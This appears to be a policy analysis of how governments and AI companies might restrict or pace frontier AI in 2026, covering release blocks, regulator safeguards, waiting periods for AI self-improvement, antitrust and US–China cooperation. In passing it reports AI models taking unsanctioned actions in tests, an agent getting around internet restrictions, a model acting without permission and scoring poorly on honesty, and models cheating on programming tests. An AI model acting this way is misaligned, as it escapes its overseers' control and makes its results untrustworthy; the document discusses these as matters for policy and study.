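On 26 June OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models, including the flagship Sol, to a small group of customers. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organisations, all government-approved. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI shared the names with the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was acting at the government's request and didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default".

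OpenAI described this as voluntary, but refusing would have been risky, as it had just seen Anthropic lose its best product overnight. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the path in the executive order.

On the day GPT-5.6 launched, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary programme was really a compulsory licensing regime. Ball had helped write the administration's AI strategy before leaving the White House. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. He also doubted that the administration had the expertise to write a good standard soon. Yet he thought the security concerns were legitimate, and blamed officials and their allies who had spent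 the previous year playing them down.

Ball was criticising restrictions on a product of his future employer, OpenAI. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) had announced on 18 June that he would start on 6 July. He said the essay did not represent OpenAI's views. In July he predicted that the administration would end up discouraging the use of Chinese models, and David Sacks asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture for OpenAI's benefit. Ball replied that he wasn't recommending the policy, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

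The government allowed general releases sooner than Ball predicted. He expected it to refuse them all until it had a safety standard, but Fable returned on 1 July, and on 8 July the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch without the public learning what test it had passed. Ball was right about the missing standards, since the administration reportedly finished its framework only in early August and then did not publish it.

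SmarterX summarises his remedy as the company-level regulation he had already argued for with Ramakrishnan, in which government-certified auditors would check each company against its own published safety framework. Officials would then have fewer chances to say no. But the companies would write the rules that the auditors applied, so a weak framework could pass.

### How far the objection holds

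The June events strongly support the claim about discretion. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. If so, an official with the power to block a model over any jailbreak could block whichever models they chose. A law could narrow this choice by allowing blocks only when the danger is serious, but someone would still have to judge what is serious.

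Governments almost certainly want frontier AI. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the NSA to work on offensive hacking. The order of 2 June would also give the government a thirty-day head start on each new model. That is short, but if the government could then delay everyone else's access, it would have sole use of the model for as long as the delay lasted and the company kept supplying it. A ban on release would not by itself have this effect, because it doesn't require the company to give officials access to the model.

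Officials can also offer to lift an order in return for concessions. Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day suspension uses up about 15 per cent of it, so a company has good reason to settle even when it thinks the order is wrong. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models, dedicated staff, a significant allocation of computing power and an early look at its reports on malicious users. Some of this continued work that had begun long before June, and all of it had a plausible security purpose.

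None of it amounts to political loyalty, though Lutnick did say that his department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), a (vague) phrase that could cover almost anything. The Center for American Progress imagines worse cases, in which the White House makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. The think tank offers no evidence that either has happened, and it grants that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos.

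The weakest part of the objection is the step from a government showing favouritism to a government entrenching itself. In June the models were available again within three weeks, reporters covered the dispute, and members of Congress from both parties questioned Kessler about his bureau's methods. A government that wanted to entrench itself would have to withstand this kind of scrutiny as well as block a model. Control over releases could help it stay in power, particularly close to an election, but would not be enough on its own.

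### When a company refused the government

Anthropic and the Pentagon had already fallen out in early 2026 over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage. Just Security dates the designation to February, but Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) dates it to March. Anthropic went to court, and the two sides were still litigating in August, according to the Center for American Progress.

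Anthropic's refusal resembles an officer's refusal to carry out an order, the kind of check that AI might otherwise remove. If every supplier delivers whatever officials ask for, there is one fewer group of people who can refuse.

The opposite view is that Anthropic was overriding elected authority. Voters did not elect Amodei, but they do elect the president and Congress, who decide with the courts what the armed forces may lawfully do. A supplier with a veto over military operations might use it for worse reasons next time, or withdraw its product in the middle of a war.

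Anthropic could only withhold its own product, not stop the government from acting, which weakens this argument. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. The Pentagon was entitled to choose a supplier with fewer conditions. The supply-chain designation is harder to defend, because it could punish Anthropic well beyond the lost contract and deter other companies from refusing. But the critics are right that a company's terms of service are a poor place to settle how a state may watch its citizens, since the company can rewrite them whenever it likes.

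Some observers suspected that the June order was further punishment for Anthropic, though Just Security reports this as speculation. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against it, because OpenAI had no such quarrel with the Pentagon. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order. Without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor the government could show whether that treatment was fair.

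### What each safeguard would prevent

Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four risks that Anthropic's June framework covers, which include hacking. That limit would stop an agency from openly rejecting a model because it disliked the model's politics, but the agency could still use one of the four risks as a pretext. Every frontier model has some hacking ability, so an official who wanted to hurt a company could cite that as the reason for blocking its model.

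Published standards make it harder for a government to refuse approval on a pretext, because a company can point to a rival that got approval with the same result. The government could publish the passing mark and still reasonably keep the questions secret, since developers could train a model to pass questions they had seen. For jailbreaks, Anthropic has proposed scoring four things: how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. But a government could still publish a standard that only its favourite company could meet.

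Deadlines prevent officials from blocking a product by failing to act, and they matter more for emergency orders than for routine tests. If emergency orders lapsed after 14 days unless a judge extended them, the Fable suspension would have ended only four days earlier, but Commerce would have needed to persuade a judge to keep it in place any longer. A 14-day limit would still not help a campaign that lost access to a model for the last two weeks before an election.

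Officials should also have to give their reasons in writing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Written reasons would commit the agency to an account it couldn't quietly change later. Any secret evidence could go in an annex for judges and a few legislators. An official could still give a false reason, so somebody must have the authority to check it.

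A court could reverse a decision that the agency refused to reconsider, but the 2018 export-control law exempts the Commerce Department from the statute that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, and they can't review a deal that nobody challenges. OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no order to take to court.

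For this reason the Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply no matter which legal power the government uses. A law could require agencies to disclose informal requests as well. The think tank also suggests letting Congress override a restriction, but a president could normally veto the override. A more effective rule would make long restrictions expire unless Congress approved them.

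Separate testers would make it harder for officials to order a convenient finding. CAISI and the export-control bureau both answer to Lutnick, and Ball writes that officials fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him. In aviation, a board independent of the FAA investigates crashes, so the regulator doesn't judge its own mistakes. An independent testing body could do the same for AI, but officials could ignore its results unless the law allowed them to block a model only after an adverse finding. Under that rule, an abuse would need the cooperation of two organisations. However, if the testers missed a real danger, the agency couldn't block the model.

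### Limits on the government's own use of AI

These safeguards all concern what a government does to companies, and none limits what it does with a model once it has one, which is what the objection is ultimately about. Amodei's June essay makes four proposals about that use.

- Autonomous weapons would have to answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A judge or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise and obey legitimate oversight.
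- The government could not use fully autonomous weapons against people inside the country, and the ban would ideally cover the police as well as the army.
- The government could no longer buy Americans' data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, which current law permits.
- Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory case, would have access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government may use in that case.

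The ban on domestic use is the clearest of these safeguards, because a violation would be hard to hide or explain away. An off switch works only if the judge is willing to use it and the engineers are willing to connect it. Training weapons to obey legitimate oversight is riskier still, because testing could fail to detect a hidden loyalty.

Equal access to AI would make it less worthwhile for a government to block a model to gain an advantage over citizens. Suppose an agency kept a model off the market and then used it to investigate a newspaper's taxes. The newspaper would have a right to a model at least as good, so the agency would have to share the blocked model or use a weaker one. The right wouldn't cover secret surveillance or election strategy, where the government doesn't notify the people it is acting against.

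### A regulator with and without safeguards

The four questions give quite different answers for a regulator that works as Commerce did in June and one with all the safeguards above.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act alone? | The head of one department, by private letter | The agency, but only for a short emergency; a longer block needs an adverse test result and a judge's approval |
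| Who can see it? | The company and whichever officials the department tells | The public sees the order, the standard and the main reasons; judges and some legislators see the secret evidence |
| Who can stop it? | The president, or a court if the company has grounds to sue and dares to | A judge, or testers who find no serious danger |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, when the department agrees or a new government takes over | Yes, because the order lapses unless someone renews it |

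The safeguards would slow the government down even when it was right to act. If foreign spies had found a way to use Mythos 5 against power stations, nobody would want Commerce to wait for a hearing, so the agency should keep a brief emergency power. The safeguards would also work only if the government obeyed its courts. If it didn't, stopping it would depend on people refusing its orders, as it would in any country.

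Voting down Amodei's plan would leave the Commerce Department's current power in place. The department relied on an existing export law, and it can send the same kind of letter again at any time. To prevent that, Congress would have to amend the export law or attach the same safeguards to it.

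## Rules and agreements that slow all the leading companies

Even with every safeguard, a power to block dangerous models deals with one model at a time. A company could pass each test and still get so far ahead that no rival or government could restrain it. Amodei proposes a waiting period mainly so that people can keep up with AI that builds better AI. The waiting period could also keep the leading companies closer together if it applied to all of them.

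### How a lead of months could become dominance

Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. AI companies have practiced modest forms of it for years, such as using models to write code that filters training data or to help their chips calculate more efficiently. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt the full form, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, warned that the full form could increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

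The leading companies are somewhere in between. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its systems, and that Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. More code isn't necessarily more progress, so a more useful measure is METR's estimate in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing AI research accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. But according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's plan, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

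Some researchers think the companies exaggerate. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote in June that they were all jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares days before it published its warning.

If the companies are right, small leads will matter much more than they do now. A company three months ahead of its rivals today has a somewhat better product for three months. If each model speeds up work on the next, the leader gets every speed-up three months before its rivals, and the same three-month lead becomes a larger gap in ability. The leader could end up with hacking or weapons-design abilities that nobody else could match, the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about. Outsiders might not notice in time, because the company may not have released its strongest models.

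*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that fully automated research might make software progress ten times as fast. It also lists obstacles, none of which it considers decisive: good ideas get harder to find, experiments use a lot of computing power, and training a new model from scratch takes time. Computing power looks like the most serious obstacle, since a company with ten times as many ideas would still have to test them on the same chips.

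### What a waiting period would do

Under Amodei's proposal, a company that had trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control. The wait wouldn't by itself stop the company from selling the model or using it for other work.

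Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. During that time, it will still use the new model for safety and security research once it has confirmed the model is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

Researchers would use the wait to study the new model. According to Freedom Bunker, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. It makes sense to look for such behaviour before a model helps train its successor, which might inherit it.

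The exemption for safety work could become a loophole. Suppose engineers ask a new model to find out why an older one cheats on programming tests. The fix might also make the older model better at programming. A company could honestly call this safety work, but a careless company could make the same claim about most of its research. Embedded evaluators who can read the records of how staff use the model could challenge such a claim, but nobody outside the company could.

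A law would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities". OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. But Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who proposed it, says perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques like step-by-step reasoning. If the law relied on perplexity alone, a company could make a model much more useful for research without triggering the wait.

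Some people who take the danger seriously don't want to slow down yet. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue that the US government should prepare for pacing with measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown. Anthropic's trial fits that advice well because it puts little burden on the company and may show how people try to get around a wait, before Congress has to write one into law.

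### A toy model of the race

The following model is illustrative. Its numbers are convenient for arithmetic and aren't estimates of how fast any company works.

Suppose the leading company needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. The second model then takes 80 days, the third about 53 and the fourth about 36. If this continued forever, the total time would be

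120 / (1 − 1/1.5) = 360 days.

In theory, the company would build an unlimited number of models in less than a year. No real company could do this, but the example shows how a steady improvement per model can lead to runaway progress.

A rival follows the same path 90 days behind. Although that lag stays constant, the leader works a little over twice as fast as the rival on day 200, almost 8 times as fast by day 350, and about 86 times as fast by day 359.

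Suppose a law requires at least *w* days between speed-ups. In 90 days, the leader can gain about 90/*w* speed-ups on the rival, so it works at most about 1.5^(90/*w*) times as fast as the rival.

| Minimum wait | Speed-ups in 90 days, on average | Leader's speed compared with the rival's, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6.4 | 13.6 times |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 1.8 times |
| 75 days | 1.2 | 1.6 times |
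| 90 days | 1 | 1.5 times |

These figures are averages, because speed-ups come in whole steps. With a 75-day wait, the leader would sometimes be one speed-up ahead (1.5 times as fast) and sometimes two (2.25 times as fast).

A 75-day wait would keep the companies fairly close, while a 14-day wait would still let the leader get far ahead. In this model, a 14-day minimum has no effect on the first six AI models, since each takes longer than that to build. The trial may still be good practice, but such a short wait would do little to prevent dominance.

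The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every model speeds up research by the same factor. If ideas or chips run short, the runaway slows or stops without any law.
- The rival learns nothing from the leader. If it can copy the leader's methods, the gap will be smaller.
- Research speed is a fair measure of advantage. A company only 1.6 times as fast might still be the first to find a decisive weapon.
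- The law really does keep speed-ups apart.
- Every company obeys it.

Amodei's proposal may not satisfy the fourth assumption. It holds each new model back for a set time, but a company could use the previous model to keep building in the meantime. With a 75-day wait for each model, the toy company's speed-ups would come 105 days apart at first, then 78, 53 and 43. This is slower than with no rule, but the company would keep accelerating. To prevent that, the law would have to limit how often a company can start using a better model for research, or the agency would have to keep extending the wait.

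The rule would also fail to prevent dominance if one company were exempt. Suppose the leader has to wait at least 75 days between speed-ups, but the rival 90 days behind it doesn't. The rival would overtake the leader around day 403 and reach its own runaway by day 450, when the leader would have had only five speed-ups. The rule would only have changed which company dominated. A US law wouldn't cover Chinese developers, which is one reason Amodei also wants agreements between countries.

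Lifland uses a much more detailed model to estimate how long a wait would delay dangerous AI. If a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All of these figures are medians with a lot of uncertainty. Lifland thinks the 60-to-90-day wait would help but wants an even longer one.

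A waiting period therefore looks better at keeping companies close together than at giving everyone more time. That makes it much more useful if the main worry is one company's power than if it is losing control of AI, since several companies could make the same mistake at about the same time.

### Why restraint by one company is fragile

Anthropic has not adopted the wait it wants Congress to impose. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Häggström supposes that AI would be beyond Anthropic's control after six more generations of Claude, by which point the waits would total 84 days. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whether or not competitors do the same.

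Häggström is among those who want the leading companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. A famous company that shut down its research might frighten governments into acting. But it might also lose its customers and best researchers to a less careful rival, leaving the danger roughly unchanged. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find this out in time.

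Anthropic has already weakened earlier promises. In 2023 it committed to define its ASL-4 safety requirements before it reached the level below, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without doing everything it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy defines capability thresholds for ASL-4.

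In February 2026, the company dropped a more important promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that under its new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, given what happens in the toy model to the company that waits alone. But the pledge no longer applies when the race is closest, and the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

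In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. He said no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't finished. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

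However, Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and Lifland estimates from his model that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The time spent on security may be worth more than this estimate implies, because a thief who stole the next model could ignore every rule in Amodei's plan. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month, which it said was to protect against theft. The delay was real, but Amodei may have described it as pacing only afterwards.

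OpenAI has stopped work more abruptly. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it intended to deploy, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Days later it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on honesty tests and had sometimes acted without permission.

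This gave Anthropic an opportunity to respond in kind. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it restricted Mythos to vetted organisations. By then Google had begun releasing its Gemini 4 models. Freedom Bunker counts four between mid-October and 18 November, the last of which Google says leads an index of programming agents. Google did not respond to others' pauses by slowing its releases, though this does not show that it neglected safety.

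In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI said the September pause had been a real competitive setback and called for shared standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI also said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

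Amodei has a more hopeful account of competition, which he calls a race to the top. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits say they chose the company because of it, and rivals copy it to attract the same people. Embedded evaluators are a good example, since OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to them the same day. But a company can let evaluators in and still release its models on schedule. Rivals have much less reason to copy a practice that requires them to give up their lead.

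### When rivals agree to slow down

An agreement among the leading companies would let each slow down without falling behind the others, but it could break the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects, and judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI development as a restriction of output, which is normally illegal without any weighing. In that case, a good safety reason would be unlikely to make the pact legal.

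If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that none of them would train a larger model before June, the agreement would look a lot like a restriction of output, which can violate antitrust law. The legal risk would be much lower if they only told one another about a new way to jailbreak their models, because the antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause problems. The risk from a joint safety test that every model must pass before release is somewhere in between. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, discussing release dates, training budgets and the pace of innovation carries more antitrust risk than sharing information about threats.

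Antitrust experts disagree about how courts would view a slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by emphasising the slowdown instead of the safety work. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition.

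Cooperation on safety can also make products worse. European car makers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI companies could likewise agree on a weak safety standard that none of them wants to spend money to exceed.

*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A coordinated slowdown probably needs an antitrust waiver, but conversations about safety may not.

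Altman replied that companies could begin without an exemption or a new law, as OpenAI had with its safety cases (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Several current and former antitrust officials broadly agreed. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with concerns.

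Altman was right about the measures he described, because a company can write safety cases, admit evaluators and slow its own work without consulting anyone. But OpenAI's November essay proposes that rival companies adopt shared limits on how capable their models may become, which raises the antitrust problem again. The essay also gives governments no specific role and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

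The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. New guidance would help, but private plaintiffs could still sue over a pacing agreement even if the agencies promised not to.

If Congress imposed a waiting period, it would avoid most of this trouble. Each company would be obeying a law rather than a deal with its rivals, and no frontier developer in the country could opt out. But Congress may take years to pass such a law. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, with embedded evaluators to check compliance.

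### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think that rules to slow AI would mainly protect the companies asking for them. This is a charge of regulatory capture, and it combines three premises:

1. The established companies draft the rules.
2. They supply the experts who apply the rules.
3. They can bear the cost of complying, and smaller rivals can't.

If all three are true, the rules will tend to keep new competitors out, whatever their original purpose.

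Aidan Gomez of Cohere wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" must not write the rules for such an important technology. Leading companies are already trying to shape those rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published plans for federal law, and thezvi reports that they and Google intend to set up a standards body by early 2027. A company that helps choose a safety threshold can influence when a rival's product passes it. OpenAI's proposed measure, for example, uses perplexity figures that come from its own internal code and that outsiders can't verify.

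The premise about experts is also mostly true. CAISI would have to hire many of its staff from industry, and evaluators depend on the companies for access. But the same is true of most technical regulators, and a regulator without experts would be easier to fool.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an antitrust agency, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulation could shield them from new competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, makes a similar point about rules that only companies with many lawyers can afford to follow. David Sacks calls the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel.

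Size thresholds, such as the financial limits in Anthropic's framework, partly address the burden on smaller companies. But a company that has just grown past them would face the same duties as Google with far less money. Congress could phase the duties in, though a dangerous model would still need testing immediately.

A better reply is that a well-designed waiting period would apply to the leaders first. Anthropic's trial covers only models that advance the frontier. If a law did the same, a company that was catching up could use its new models immediately while the leaders had to wait, which would help challengers. The exemption would have to end when a challenger reached the frontier, or that challenger would become the exempt rival in the toy model.

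Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities" but doesn't specify what they must be greater than. If the comparison is with the best model anyone has built, only the leading companies have to wait. If it is with the company's own previous model, challengers have to wait too, which helps the leaders stay ahead. Congress should choose the first version if it wants to limit concentrated power.

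The charge of regulatory capture is therefore strongest against an antitrust exemption combined with standards that the leading companies write themselves, and much weaker against a waiting period of this kind, which would take away a large part of their advantage.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would rather leave safety to the companies. He argues that they have a strong incentive to fix misbehaving models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. This argument holds for harm to customers, but not for accidents in internal testing, such as the Hugging Face attack.

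### Nadella's condition

Satya Nadella welcomed both "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but Hindustan Times' *‘Can’t be controlled by a handful’* quotes him as saying that a handful of entities must not control the effort, and that it needs broad representation from across the industry, different countries and academia. Microsoft is not a neutral party. It owned roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI in 2026, according to AI Central, and Nadella used the same post to promote Microsoft's own approach. His condition is still sensible, because an agreement to slow AI also gives someone the power to decide who may go faster.

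OpenAI's plan for agreed limits between companies doesn't meet the condition as it stands. The planned standards body wouldn't either if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept control of it. The three companies could give most of the votes to academics, smaller companies and public representatives from several countries, and limit themselves to providing technical evidence. Such a body would decide more slowly, and some of its members would understand the models less well than the companies do.

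A waiting period set by law could come closer, because elected legislators would decide its length. But Amodei would also let an agency extend it substantially. If officials could extend it for one company but not its rival, they could choose which company came to dominate. The law should require any extension to apply equally to every frontier company.

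## Cooperation between countries

A waiting period in US law would apply to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not to DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of China's leading developers. The danger is less immediate than in the toy model because the Chinese developers are further behind than the exempt rival there, but a long US slowdown would give them time to catch up. Amodei therefore wants governments to agree on limits too.

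### Four forms of cooperation

International cooperation on AI can ask very little of a government or a great deal.

1. **Exchange of information.** Governments warn one another about incidents and risks. Nobody has to change what they are doing.
2. **Common standards among democracies.** Friendly governments require the same tests and safeguards from their own developers.
3. **Agreed limits with inspection.** Rival governments, including the United States and China, accept a limit on training and let others check that they keep to it.
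4. **A world authority.** No one may carry out a large training run without permission from a single international body.

| | Exchange of information | Common standards among democracies | Agreed limits with inspection | World authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act alone? | Every government and company, as before | Any country outside the group | A government that cheats or withdraws | The authority, unless its members must consent |
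| Who can see it? | Governments, as far as each chooses to tell the others | Regulators in the member countries | Inspectors and the other side's intelligence services | The authority, and whoever it reports to |
| Who can stop it? | Nobody new | Each member's regulator, on its own territory | The other parties, by retaliating | The authority can stop developers, but only its members could stop the authority |
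| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, at any time | Yes, by changing national law | Yes, by withdrawing | Perhaps not, if the members have given up the means to resist it |

A country could leave any of the first three arrangements and keep its own chips, models and engineers. This makes those arrangements less reliable, but it also means the people running them couldn't easily dominate member countries.

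### Democracies first

Amodei would start with cooperation among democracies, use export controls to keep them ahead of China, and seek agreements with authoritarian states while they hold that lead. In June he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries, The Decoder reports. In September he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

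Others would also start with domestic measures. The economist Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, calls China "a bridge we won't cross" until the American companies have solved their own coordination problem. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) likewise puts an industry standard first, followed by a way to check compliance, a law, and finally international agreements. This order is practical because Washington can't credibly promise China that American companies will respect a limit that no American law imposes.

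The size of the US lead over China determines how much democracies can slow AI development without falling behind. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and that its models are about eight months ahead. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their current pace, China would catch up in 16 months. If the lead were two years, catching up would take four. These calculations don't account for Chinese companies learning partly by copying American models, so a slower American industry would probably slow them too.

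Export controls have worked better on the machines that make chips than on the chips themselves. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in 2025 that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips a year, against more than 10 million for the United States and its allies, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Consider Tougher Chip Controls to Halt China’s AI Rise*. IFP explains that this difference of at least 50-fold shrinks to tenfold in practice because Chinese companies also buy foreign chips legally, smuggle them, order them through front companies and rent them in other countries. The White House has claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

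On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to put three bipartisan bills into the annual defence act, InfoCom reports. The MATCH Act would extend controls on an important type of chipmaking machine to the whole of China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would put into law restrictions on exporting the most advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where chips are. IFP thinks that tighter controls, together with measures against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), could in the best case extend the US lead to more than two years. Anthropic gives a range of 12 to 24 months. Both figures are uncertain. IFP relies on a US industry estimate for the effect of distillation, and Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition.

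China can retaliate because it controls much of the supply of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and because American data centres use many Chinese components. NDTV also reports that Beijing has avoided the Nvidia H200 chips that Trump was willing to sell, in order to develop its own chip industry. If that industry succeeds, the United States will lose its lead in chips, and chips will become harder to count.

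### Seeking a lead and an agreement at once

In his September essay, Amodei urged the US government to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, but also to seek China's cooperation. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he also wanted the government to stop China from using data centres abroad.

Chinese officials reacted mainly to the first request. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. The commerce ministry rejected American accusations about distillation and said the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry".

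The state-run Global Times was harsher, calling the essay "packed with containment provisions" and a "Cold War playbook". Alberto attributes the second phrase to Xi Jinping, but KPBS traces it to the newspaper's editorial, which doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything. Leicht and Singer do think Beijing rejected a slowdown, but they expect its position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

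Several critics think Amodei's approach makes agreement less likely. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, accuses him of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself because another's defensive measures look aggressive. If the United States restricts chips so that it can develop AI more carefully, China may see this as an attempt to gain military superiority and respond by building AI faster. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger", and suggests emphasising what both countries stand to lose.

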